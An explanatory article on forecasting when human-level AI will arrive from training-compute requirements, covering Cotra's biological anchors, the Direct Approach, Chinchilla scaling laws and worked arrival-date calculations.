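# Estimating when human-level AI will arrive from the cost of computing

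## How a budget is turned into an arrival date

Compute-based forecasting is a way to estimate when artificial intelligence will match human abilities, based on how much calculation it takes to produce such a system. The forecaster guesses how much arithmetic the training would need, compares that with the largest training run so far, and works out how many years of rising budgets, cheaper hardware and better algorithms it would take to close the gap. Versions of the idea go back to 1970. The modern one dates from 2020, when Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote a report estimating when somebody would be able to afford the training run.

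### What the money buys

Modern AI systems learn from examples. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI*, a lay summary of Cotra's report, uses the case of a program that tells dogs from cats. Nobody can write step-by-step rules for recognizing a dog in a picture, so engineers start with a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers (its parameters) that begin as random values. They feed in a labelled photo, check the output, and adjust the numbers slightly so that the output for similar photos is more accurate. After enough photos, the network can tell the animals apart. This process is called the training run. It happens once per model, and copying the trained model afterwards costs almost nothing. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, had already noticed this about speech software, which took months or years to train but reached every customer already trained.

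The price of a run depends on how much arithmetic it contains, measured in FLOP. One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A figure such as 5e26 FLOP (a 5 with 26 zeros after it) is the total number of operations in a run. Computer makers quote speeds in FLOP per second, usually written FLOPS, which is easy to confuse with FLOP. A machine that does 1e18 FLOP per second would need almost sixteen years to finish a run of 5e26 FLOP.

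Companies keep paying for larger runs partly because of scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its parameters, data and compute. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, reviews the evidence. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the error of language models fell along a smooth curve as these inputs grew, with trends spanning a millionfold range. The curve is a power law: error is proportional to compute raised to a small negative power.

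A model's error falls very slowly as compute grows. In the interview *Toby Ord on graphs AI companies would prefer you didn't (fully) understand*, the philosopher Toby Ord says that each halving of the remaining error takes a million times as much compute, which he calls "quite bad scaling". That implies a scaling exponent of about 0.05, so ten times the compute removes roughly 11% of the error. Ord has a point about value for money, but the return is predictable enough for a company to plan around. The bigger problem for a forecaster is that no scaling law specifies the error at which a model becomes as capable as a person, so the compute requirement has to be estimated some other way.

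Raw FLOP are also a poor way to compare training runs from different years, because algorithms improve. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had fallen by a factor of 44 by 2019. Forecasters account for this by using effective compute, which is training FLOP multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year.

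### "How much until AGI?"

If more compute reliably gives better systems, and compute has a price, then the arrival of human-level AI seems to depend on how much someone can spend. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on AI safety, made this argument in a YouTube interview with Gordon Einstein. Windows Central's *AI safety researcher says it's no longer a question of how long* quotes him as saying that people used to ask how long it would be until AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI), and that the better question now is "how much until AGI?" He added, "If you have enough money to buy enough compute, you can build it today." Smith (2026), in *Roman Yampolskiy*, an article that its own publisher labels AI-generated, attributes a similar remark to one of his social media posts, which gives the reason as "The scaling laws, they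 work."

Taken literally, this claim can't be tested, because nobody could spend the sum it requires. Yampolskiy concedes that the sum would be insane and would go on buying all the compute in the world. Karnofsky, considering the models and prices of 2021, estimated that the training Cotra had in mind would cost around a million trillion dollars, far more than total world wealth.

Windows on Theory's *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022) openly assumes that "scale is all you need" in order to estimate how much scale is needed and at what cost, and it stresses how uncertain the answer is. It treats the assumption as optimistic, which seems right. Karnofsky lists what the assumption leaves out: a developer also has to hire researchers, run experiments, and find a way to give the model an enormous number of tries at the task that matters. He allows that for a task like original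 science, this last step may be prohibitively difficult however much compute is available.

### What is supposed to arrive

Forecasts in this field aim at different things, and a forecaster who changes the target changes the required compute along with it.

Human-level AI is a system that can do the mental work people do, but definitions differ on which people to compare it with. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg defines minimal AGI as an agent that handles the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expects full AGI, which could also produce work like new scientific theories and symphonies, three to six years after that. Shah and colleagues, including Legg, set the bar at the 99th percentile of skilled adults over a wide range of non-physical tasks.

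Cotra's target was transformative AI, meaning AI whose impact on the world would match that of the industrial revolution. Karnofsky uses the term more specifically for AI that can automate essentially all the human activities that speed up science and technology. Because transformative AI is defined by its effects, no exam can settle whether it has arrived. Factories, laws and habits also take time to change, and more training compute doesn't obviously shorten that time.

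Full automation of work is an even stricter standard. Shah and colleagues report that the 2023 survey of AI researchers gave an aggregate 50% date of 2047 for unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, thirteen years earlier than the 2022 survey. Researchers in the same 2023 survey gave 2116 as the date when machines could fully automate every occupation. A machine able to do every task could presumably do every job, so the extra 69 years come from the wording. That gap is much larger than most of the adjustments forecasters argue over.

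Automated coding, the narrowest target, is AI that can replace an AI company's entire coding staff. Some recent forecasters estimate when it will arrive because a company that automates its own programming might reach the other targets sooner.

### The formula

Call the required compute R, the largest training run today C, and the factor by which effective compute grows each year G. After t years the largest run has an effective size of C × G^t. Set that equal to R, take logarithms, and the date drops out:

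**arrival date = start date + log(R / C) / log(G)**

The numerator is the gap in orders of magnitude, and the denominator is the number of orders of magnitude by which the gap shrinks each year. The logarithms are in base ten, but any base gives the same date.

G is the product of four factors: growth in spending, growth in hardware price-performance (the computation one dollar of hardware buys), growth in the length of runs, and algorithmic progress. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind paper, multiplies three trends from the past decade. Compute per dollar has risen about 1.5 times a year, investment in hardware about 2.5 times and algorithmic efficiency about 3 times. The paper rounds the product, 11.25, down to 10, or one order of magnitude a year. It adds that each factor is uncertain and that the uncertainties compound, so the true rate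 could be much higher or lower.

That product leaves out run length, so it assumes that training runs will stay as long as they are now, although they have grown longer in the past. A speaker in Epoch AI's *AI in 2040*, a conversation from a research group that tracks AI trends, says that longer runs were a big part of the growth in training compute. He also thinks that some of the longer runs, at a few months each, have already happened, and he expects growth to slow. If "spending" means the cost of buying chips, run length should be a separate factor in G. But a bill for chip-hours used already includes run length, and counting it again would inflate G.

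A larger mistake, and an easy one to make, is to use different base years for R and C. Both have to refer to the algorithms of the same year. If R assumes the algorithms of 2020, as Cotra's figures do, and C is the raw FLOP count of a run in 2025, the calculation leaves out five years of algorithmic progress. At 3 times a year that is a factor of 243, and with G at 10 the date comes out about 2.4 years too late. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and count the same progress twice. This happens if someone estimates that better algorithms will have reduced the requirement to 1e30 by 2030, puts 1e30 into the formula with a 2025 start, and leaves algorithmic progress inside G. The date then comes out about 2.4 years too early.

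### A worked example

The table below uses C = 5e26 FLOP in mid-2025 and G = 10. These inputs and the three values of R are round numbers chosen to illustrate the arithmetic. The last column instead uses G = 3.16, the square root of ten. This halves the logarithmic growth rate, so effective compute takes two years to grow tenfold.

| Required compute R (FLOP, 2025 algorithms) | Gap R / C | Arrival if G = 10 | Arrival if G = 3.16 |
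|---|---|---|---|
| 1e30 | 2,000 | late 2028 | early 2032 |
| 1e33 | 2 million | late 2031 | early 2038 |
| 1e36 | 2 billion | late 2034 | early 2044 |

For the first row, the logarithm of 2,000 is 3.3, so the gap takes 3.3 years to close at one order of magnitude a year.

The third column shows why people like this method. If two forecasters disagree about R by a factor of a million, their dates differ by only six years. But the dates also depend on G. Reading across the table, slower growth delays arrival by 3.3 years in the first row and 9.3 in the last, because a change in G lengthens or shortens the entire wait proportionally. Uncertainty about R therefore matters little only if the growth trend continues, and the larger R is, the longer the trend has to continue.

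With the unrounded growth factors from Genewein and colleagues, the 2,000-fold gap closes in a little over three years. Over that time, spending grows about 18-fold, compute per dollar about 3.6-fold, and algorithmic efficiency about 31-fold. The "1e30" run at the end therefore uses roughly 3e28 actual FLOP, but better algorithms let it achieve as much as 1e30 FLOP would have in 2025.

This partly answers Yampolskiy's question. To find "how much", we use the same equation but fix the date and solve for the budget. For R = 1e30 in mid-2025, the required budget was 2,000 times the price of the largest run, unrealistically assuming that the buyer could find that many chips at the going rate. After three years of waiting, it falls to about 18 times. The cost of human-level AI therefore changes every year, so the answer to "how much" still depends on "how long".

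### What a single windfall is worth

Growth rates describe things that keep happening. Suppose something happens once: a government multiplies the budget by k, or a laboratory finds a method that needs k times less compute. In the formula it makes no difference which, since C becoming kC and R becoming R/k both shrink the gap by the same factor. The logarithm of a quotient is a difference, so

log(R / kC) / log(G) = log(R / C) / log(G) − log(k) / log(G)

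and the date moves earlier by log(k) / log(G) years. R and C don't appear in that last term. The windfall is worth the same whether human-level AI is near or far.

At G = 10, doubling the budget brings the arrival date forward by 0.3 years, or under four months, and halving the budget delays it by the same amount. Multiplying the budget by ten brings the date forward by a year, so bringing it forward by a decade would require a budget ten billion times larger. One-off changes matter more when the background trend is slow. At G = 3.16, doubling the budget brings the date forward by about seven months.

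The rule holds only if spending rises above the trend and stays above it. A company that spends next year's budget this year gets a head start, but loses it when the original schedule reaches the same level of spending. Stretching a run from three months to six gains only a couple of weeks, because doubling the compute is worth 3.6 months by the rule but the run finishes three months later.

### From brain speed to training cost

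The first people to make this kind of estimate asked how fast a computer must be to match a brain, and when a machine of that speed would be affordable. They did not consider training runs. Shah and colleagues trace the approach to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1970 combined an estimate of the number of neurons in the brain with the trend towards smaller components and projected an intelligent machine for 1993, give or take ten years.

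Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the comparison much more concrete. His 1998 chapter starts from the retina, which processes about ten images a second, each of a million points. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to do the equivalent work at one point, so matching a retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 100 trillion instructions a second.

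In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) explains how he reached that number. In 1974 he estimated the requirement at one trillion operations a second, and thought an Apollo-scale effort could build such a machine in about ten years for a few billion dollars. No such effort came, and by the end of the 1970s he was allowing twenty years for a supercomputer. By the mid-1980s he had raised the estimate to 10 trillion and expected a $10,000 computer to reach it in about 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he raised it to 100 trillion and expected a $1,000 computer to reach it by about 2030. Most of the delay came from the smaller budget, because the requirement grew a hundredfold over that period while the sum he expected anyone to spend shrank more than a millionfold.

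Moravec also distinguished, at least sometimes, between when the hardware would be available and when human-level AI would arrive. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary hardware in the 2020s. In *Rise of the Robots*, he predicted that robots with computers of that same power, 100 trillion instructions a second, would start to rival human intelligence by 2050. These dates leave two decades or more for something other than buying the computer.

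Others ran the same comparison. Its simplest form, which Bostrom gives in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, is to estimate the brain's computing capacity, extend Moore's law (the steady exponential improvement of computer chips), and find when machines will have enough raw power. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, in 2029. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ray Kurzweil*, he traces the prediction to his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Legg's forecast, in the December 2009 post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, begins with the speeds of the fastest computers over the previous fifty years. Al Fin (2009), in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, summarises this forecast as human-level AI around 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval from 2018 to 2036.

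All of these forecasts estimate the price of a machine that can run a mind. But a neural network must also be trained, and training is the expensive part. Cotra's report therefore asked, in Karnofsky's paraphrase, when it would be affordable to train a model by fairly crude trial and error to do the hardest tasks humans can do. This changed R from a speed to the total number of FLOP needed for training. Cotra estimated that total from several biological comparisons, which she called anchors, and the resulting estimates differ by many orders of magnitude.

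## How much computation human-level AI might require

The anchors in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020) range from about 1e28 FLOP to about 1e41, assuming the algorithms of 2020. Cotra weights each anchor by her probability that the minimum compute required is roughly equal to that anchor's estimate.

| Anchor | What Cotra counts | Median (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
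| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32, plus a penalty for cruder machine learning | 1e28 | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | Training a brain-sized network on tasks lasting one second to 17 minutes | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | Training a network with brain-like speed but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3e33 | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | Training a brain-sized network on tasks lasting 17 minutes to 12 days | 3e34 | 30% |
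| Long-horizon network | Training a brain-sized network on tasks lasting 12 days to 32 years | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All computation in animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%. The other 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low, in which case Cotra assumes that transformative AI won't arrive this century. Some sources report the weights differently. A summary by Epoch AI, for example, swaps those of the short and long horizons.

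### What nature spent

The lifetime anchor is the simplest to calculate. Cotra puts the brain at about 1e15 FLOP per second, drawing on Carlsmith (2020), who studied how much computing power would be enough to match the brain's abilities. A person needs about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity. Multiplying the two gives 1e24 FLOP. That is only ten times the computation DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, at a cost of around $1 million.

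Cotra doesn't think a machine could learn with that little computation, so she adds three orders of magnitude. Models already need far more experience than people do. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), which would take a person about a hundred lifetimes to read. AlphaStar's training amounted to ten thousand lifetimes of StarCraft. Babies may also be born with useful knowledge that a machine would have to learn, such as a rough grasp of what faces look like. These reasons don't establish that the number should be exactly three, and Cotra says her choice was somewhat arbitrary.

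If the adjusted figure of 1e27 FLOP were right, there was a good chance that a company could have trained transformative AI in 2020 for between $30 million and $1 billion. Several companies had that much money, but none had done it. Cotra therefore rules out any requirement below 1e23 FLOP, discounts those between 1e23 and 1e27 on a sliding scale, and does not discount higher ones. This removes about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raises its median to 1e28. The step makes sense only if somebody would have recognized the opportunity and paid for it, which is plausible at $1 million but much less so at $1 billion.

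For the evolution anchor, Cotra estimates the computation performed by every nervous system over about 1e16 seconds. She assumes that the average ancestor resembled a nematode, a tiny worm whose neurons together perform perhaps 10,000 FLOP per second, and that 1e21 such animals were alive at any time. That gives 1e25 FLOP per second, or 1e41 FLOP over the whole period.

Much of evolution's computation was probably unnecessary. The size of an animal population depends on what its habitat can support, not on how many animals a search for better brains requires. Luck also often decides which animals breed. By Cotra's count, AlphaStar's training run used less computation than one second of evolution, so AlphaStar ought to be about as capable as the earliest jellyfish-like animals, but it is clearly more capable. She leaves the median at 1e41 anyway, partly to make up for things she didn't count,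 and admits this is a fudge.

### From a brain's speed to a training run

The three neural-network anchors carry 65% of the weight. They use the brain only to estimate how fast the finished model has to run, and then estimate the cost of training such a model from the way existing networks behave:

**required compute = FLOP per subjective second × horizon length × number of examples**

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process what a person would process in one second. The horizon length is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. This could be a single word if the task is predicting the next word, or years if the task is running a company.

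Here is the calculation for the medium horizon, using Cotra's central values.

1. The brain performs 1e15 FLOP per second. Cotra multiplies this by ten, because she judges the network designs of 2020 to be somewhat cruder than brains. The model therefore needs 1e16 FLOP per subjective second.
2. In ordinary networks, each parameter accounts for between 1 and 100 FLOP every time the network processes an input. Matching human speech and reaction times would take between 0.1 and 10 inputs per second. The product is anywhere from 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, and Cotra uses about 30. Dividing 1e16 by 30 gives 3e14 parameters, close to the number of synapses in a human brain.
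3. The number of training examples grows with the number of parameters P, as 1,700 × P^0.8. For 3e14 parameters that is about 6.5e14 examples, or roughly two per parameter.
4. The middle of the medium range, on a logarithmic scale, is about 32,000 subjective seconds, or nearly nine hours.
5. Multiplying 1e16 by 32,000 and by 6.5e14 gives 2e35 FLOP.

Cotra's published median is 3e34, about seven times lower than the product of the separate medians. This is probably because she combined whole probability distributions, and the median of the result need not equal that product. The difference hardly matters here, because the horizon length, which Cotra calls her biggest source of uncertainty, could be anything from one second to several years.

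Cotra's case for long horizons starts from the standard training method, which needs vastly more examples than a person does and had not improved much in this respect over decades. But a machine that transforms the economy would have to learn unfamiliar jobs about as quickly as people can. Cotra guesses that developers would have to train for this ability directly, by rewarding models that learn well (researchers call this meta-learning). Evolution produced good learners by selecting among animals whose generations lasted months or years, so she takes months or years as the default horizon.

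Training may be possible with a shorter horizon. Human trainers could reward a model for steps that usually lead to good results, without waiting for the results themselves, as a parent praises a child for brushing her teeth. Skills learned on short problems may also carry over to long ones. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota beat strong human players with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about twenty, because its excellent close combat made up for mediocre strategy. Cotra gives the medium horizon the most weight because she thinks it plausible that such methods could cut the default horizon a hundredfold or a thousandfold, though reducing it to seconds would take a much larger cut.

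Cotra also tried a simple model of training that mixes short and long tasks. A fraction q of the examples goes to skills with a one-second horizon, the same fraction of the remainder goes to the next longer horizon, and so on up to 32 years. If q is 0.8, the average horizon is 15 minutes. If q is 0.2, it is 4.4 years, about 150,000 times as long. She had no way of knowing which value of q was closer to the truth.

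### A network the size of a genome

The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information. For the genome anchor, Cotra keeps the speed of 1e16 FLOP per subjective second but gives the network only one parameter per byte, or 7.5e8 in all. That is 400,000 times fewer than in the calculation above. Cotra reasons that evolution selected among compact genomes that grow into large brains, and that researchers might be able to search in the same way. Because a smaller network needs fewer examples, the median is 3e33 FLOP, below that of the medium-horizon network, even though Cotra assumes a horizon of 1 to 32 years.

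She doubts that anyone could design such a thing soon. Each parameter would have to control more than ten million operations per second, and if that were easy, developers would already have done it to save money. She also applies both approaches to a smaller problem, training a network with less computing power than a mouse brain to learn new video games as quickly as a person. This would have cost about $200 million in 2020 by the ordinary formula, but only two or three million by the genome's parameter count. Nobody had managed it despite various attempts, which is easier to explain if the higher estimate is right.

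The genome anchor keeps its 10% weight because of a looser interpretation. A developer could train an ordinary large network mostly on short tasks, and the size of the genome might indicate how many long tasks the training would also need.

### Working back from a judge

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, proposed a method that doesn't use biology at all. They objected that Cotra's model has many free variables and spreads its answer over more than 20 orders of magnitude. They also pointed out that nobody can test it along the way, because it forecasts human-level AI and no milestones before that. Their alternative, the Direct Approach, starts from a scaling law that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022:

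**loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β**

Loss measures a language model's average error in predicting the next token. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. No amount of training removes E, because even a perfect predictor can't know exactly what a person will write next. The other two terms are the rest of the model's error and shrink towards zero as N and D grow.

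The remaining error also measures how easily the model's text can be distinguished from human text. A judge could try to decide whether a person or the model wrote a text by reading it one token at a time. Each token is a little more likely under one hypothesis than the other, so it shifts the judge's odds slightly. If the judge knows both sets of probabilities exactly, the average change in the natural logarithm of the odds per token of human text equals the remaining error.

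A judge who starts at even odds and wants to be 90% confident has to reach odds of nine to one. The natural logarithm of nine is about 2.2, so if the remaining error is 0.01 per token, an ideal judge needs about 2.2 / 0.01 = 220 tokens. People miss most of the evidence, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply this number by a slowdown factor. With a factor of 50, a human judge would need about 11,000 tokens, roughly the length of two scientific papers.

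Forecasters can estimate the compute requirement by working backwards from the performance they require. They first choose how long a text a machine must be able to write, while still passing for an expert, to count as transformative. They then find the remaining error that corresponds to that length and use the scaling law to calculate how much compute would reduce the error to that level. Epoch AI did this in an interactive forecasting model in 2023. It used the length of a scientific paper as a guide, because a machine whose papers pass for real ones could probably speed up research.

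The estimate is extremely sensitive to the judge. With the fitted constants, the remaining error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15, so a model needs about three million times the compute to fool the same judge for ten times as long. Epoch AI got its slowdown factor from an internal poll, with a median of 53 and a range from about 10 at the 15th percentile to 290 at the 85th. Across that range, the compute requirement varies by more than nine orders of magnitude. The Direct Approach is therefore no more precise than the anchors, though it should be easier to improve because researchers can measure how quickly people detect a language model. Barnett and Besiroglu propose experiments to do so.

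They describe their result as an upper bound on the computation required. If an expert can't tell a machine's work from a colleague's, the machine must be about as competent as the colleague. But a machine can be competent without passing for a person. A program can play Go superbly, for example, without playing like a human. To imitate people perfectly, a model also has to learn their habits and mistakes, so a developer who only wants the competence may need less computation.

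The bound is soft. It assumes that the scaling law holds far beyond the runs that Hoffmann and colleagues used to fit it. The slowdown factor is also a problem, because the evidence a human judge misses may include the subtle errors that make a scientific paper worthless. A machine could then pass the test without being able to do the research.

### Two billion GPT-4s

A related calculation estimates how much more compute than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, a GPT model would need to pass a Turing test. If the remaining error has to shrink by a factor of 27, the same scaling exponent gives 27^(1/0.153), or about 2 billion, times GPT-4's compute. If GPT-4 cost $10 million to train, the larger run would cost $20 quadrillion, about 200 years of world economic output. A cost that high appears to rule out reaching human-level AI by making GPT models bigger.

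Other forecasters have replied that such a bound doesn't show how much compute is needed. The estimate assumes that the model learns entirely by imitating human text, but developers can also train models in other ways, such as rewarding them for solving problems. The price would also fall with time, and if effective compute grows tenfold a year, it would increase by a factor of 2 billion in a little over nine years. The calculation is a good argument against expecting an enlarged GPT-4 within a few years, but not against expecting one within a few decades.

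Epoch AI adjusted its distribution to allow for the difference between a bound and an estimate. Its central values work out to roughly 1e35 FLOP with 2023 algorithms. It moved the whole distribution towards 1e25 FLOP, about the size of the largest training run at the time, by multiplying each value's distance from 1e25 by five-sevenths on a logarithmic scale. That factor is a judgement, and it lowers the central requirement about a thousandfold, to roughly 1e32 FLOP.

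Epoch AI's 2023 model took its compute requirement from the Direct Approach rather than Cotra's anchors. Tom Davidson's model for Open Philanthropy estimates how much more effective compute it takes to go from AI that could do 20% of cognitive work to AI that could do all of it.

### Whether brains are any guide

The obvious objection to the anchors is that we can't infer from biology how much computation a machine needs. Brains and chips work very differently, and inventions seldom arrive when some raw quantity matches its value in an animal. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* presents Cotra's method and Eliezer Yudkowsky's rejection of it. Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, expects new paradigms to make such comparisons useless.

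The brain's speed does not depend on the date of the forecast, so a forecaster in 1980 could have started from the same 1e15 FLOP per second, even though learning algorithms were far worse then than in 2020. The adjustment from brain to machine has to account for this difference, and Cotra set that adjustment at a factor of ten, largely by judgement.

If the brain estimate is too low by a factor of ten, the model in the neural-network anchors needs ten times the speed and ten times the parameters, and therefore 6.3 times as many examples. Required compute then rises 63-fold, or 1.8 orders of magnitude. That is a serious error, but it is much smaller than the gap of seven orders of magnitude between the short-horizon and long-horizon medians. Epoch AI remarks that the neural-network anchors don't really correspond to any biological process. Most of their calculation is an extrapolation from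 machine learning, so doubts about the brain estimate are much more damaging to the lifetime and evolution anchors, which together carry 15% of the weight.

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* raises the concern that Cotra's model has far more parameters than, for example, one of Kurzweil's graphs, yet still gives a very wide range of answers. The wide range seems reasonable to me, because little was known about horizon length and there was no evidence to support a narrower one.

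Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepts most of the criticism. He thinks it unlikely that anyone will build transformative AI by the blind trial and error that Cotra's figures describe. He expects narrow systems to become useful first, bring in money and data, and gradually take on broader work, with no single decisive training run at the end. He contrasts Cotra's method with climate models, which are designed to include every major influence on temperature and so can be used to estimate a particular value. Cotra's model leaves out factors that will almost certainly matter, so it can't pinpoint a year.

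Karnofsky argues that estimates based on the cost of computing can show which beliefs about when transformative AI will arrive are hard to defend. Cotra projects that by 2060 developers will be able to afford enormous training runs, with models ten times the size of a human brain and tasks that take huge amounts of computation to attempt even once. They will also have had forty years to work on everything besides computation. Karnofsky would be mildly surprised if that weren't enough. He puts the chance of transformative AI by 2060 at 50%, but could sympathize with anything from 25% to 75%. By 2100 developers should be able to afford even enough computation to rerun evolution, and he raises the chance to two in three. He puts the chance by 2036 at no less than 10%, and finds anything over 50% for that date hard to defend.

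Anchors work better as an argument against a very late date than against an early one. An anchor can suggest that some amount of compute would be enough, provided that more compute keeps producing better systems, but it can't show that a smaller amount would fail. Karnofsky says that a breakthrough in algorithms could make the giant training runs unnecessary. He caps the probability of human-level AI by 2036 at 50%, partly because of the long-horizon anchor and partly because he thinks too many uncertain things would have to go right in fifteen years.

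### A year for every factor of ten

If computation grows tenfold each year, each order of magnitude in the estimated requirement shifts the arrival date by one year. The thirteen orders of magnitude between Cotra's lowest and highest medians therefore amount to thirteen years of uncertainty about the date. Epoch AI's poll about human judges corresponds to more than nine years, and its five-sevenths adjustment corresponds to about three.

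The table below starts from the run of 5e26 FLOP in the earlier worked example. With algorithmic efficiency tripling each year for five years, that run is equivalent to about 1.2e29 FLOP using 2020 algorithms.

| Anchor | Median (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Years after mid-2025 if G = 10 | Years after mid-2025 if G = 3.16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e28 | already passed | already passed |
| Short-horizon network | 1e31 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
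| Genome | 3e33 | 4.4 | 8.8 |
| Medium-horizon network | 3e34 | 5.4 | 10.8 |
| Long-horizon network | 1e38 | 8.9 | 17.8 |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 11.9 | 23.8 |

These are estimates of how long it will take for a given amount of compute to become available, and that amount may or may not be enough for human-level AI. Cotra's median date, around 2050, was much later than most of these estimates imply because she assumed slower growth.

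To reach the evolution anchor in twelve years, with spending growing 2.5-fold a year as in the earlier example, developers would have to increase their budgets more than 50,000-fold. The cost of a training run would rise, for example, from $100 million in 2025 to over $5 trillion in 2037.

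## Whether more compute and data still produce more capable systems

A developer would spend trillions of dollars on a training run only if it expected a much better system than a cheaper run would give. The arrival dates above depend on the same expectation. The evidence for it is strong if "better" means predicting text more accurately, but more mixed if it means doing people's work.

### What ten times the compute buys

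The scaling law behind the Direct Approach is also the usual way to predict what a larger run will achieve. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind fitted it to more than 400 language models in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). People call it the Chinchilla scaling law, after the model the team then trained to test it. It predicts the loss as L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where E is the unavoidable error, A/N^α is the penalty for having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on only D tokens.

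Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute can add parameters only by using fewer tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at about the same rate as compute increases. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives this from α and β, the exponents that describe how quickly loss falls with more parameters and more tokens. The best ratio of tokens to parameters varies with compute raised to the power (α − β)/(α + β), which is close to zero because α and β are nearly equal. The ratio therefore stays at about 20 tokens per parameter, and a developer with ten times the compute should use about 3.2 times as many of each.

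The original constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the fitting software had stopped too early. Their corrected version is

**L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658**

The table applies it to Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and then to runs with ten, a hundred and a thousand times the compute.

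| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Remaining error (L − E) | Loss L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9e23 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.157 | 1.974 |
| 5.9e24 | 220 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.104 | 1.921 |
| 5.9e25 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.069 | 1.886 |
| 5.9e26 | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 0.046 | 1.863 |

Each tenfold increase removes about a third of the remaining error. The loss itself barely moves, because most of it is E. Loss is a logarithm, so it is easier to picture as a probability. From the first row to the second, the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next rises from 13.9% to 14.6%, on a geometric average. A perfect predictor would reach 16.2%. (The 11% that Ord's figure implied earlier comes from a curve with no floor, so the two percentages aren't comparable.)

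The lower rows are far outside the range of the data used to fit the law. The largest models in that data had about 16 billion parameters and were trained on about 500 billion tokens, so no run can have used much more than 5e22 FLOP. The last row is roughly ten thousand times larger. The floor, E, is also uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues give it a standard error of 0.03, which is two-thirds of the error the law predicts would remain in the last row. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested how well the law predicts large runs from small ones and found that the predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. The law is more reliable for dividing a compute budget between parameters and tokens than for predicting the loss of a run a thousand times larger than any before it.

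### From lower error to ability

DeepMind had trained an earlier model, Gopher, with about as much compute as Chinchilla, using 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. By the corrected formula, Chinchilla's loss is about 0.026, or 1.3%, lower than Gopher's. Yet Chinchilla answered 67.5% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, more than seven points above Gopher. Nobody could have predicted the size of that gain from the difference in loss, and the same drop in loss would give a different gain on a different exam.

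One problem with loss is that it averages over every token. Most tokens in a mathematical proof are routine, and only a few determine whether the proof is right. A model can therefore lower its loss by getting better at the routine tokens, without proving anything new.

Long tasks also magnify small improvements. Suppose a job takes 100 steps, and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the job 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it finishes 90% of the time. A small, smooth improvement in per-step accuracy can therefore take a model from failing most jobs to finishing most of them.

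### Measuring ability directly

Forecasters therefore also track how models do on tests. The broadest summary is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks so that models can be compared even if they were tested on different ones. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that seven more benchmarks feed into it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024, scores about 130, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores about 150. A rise from 130 to 150 need not be the same improvement as a rise from 110 to 130, because the spacing depends on the statistical model behind the index.

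Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined whether progress had sped up, using four measures. For each measure, it fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date, and checked which curve best predicted the next six months of results.

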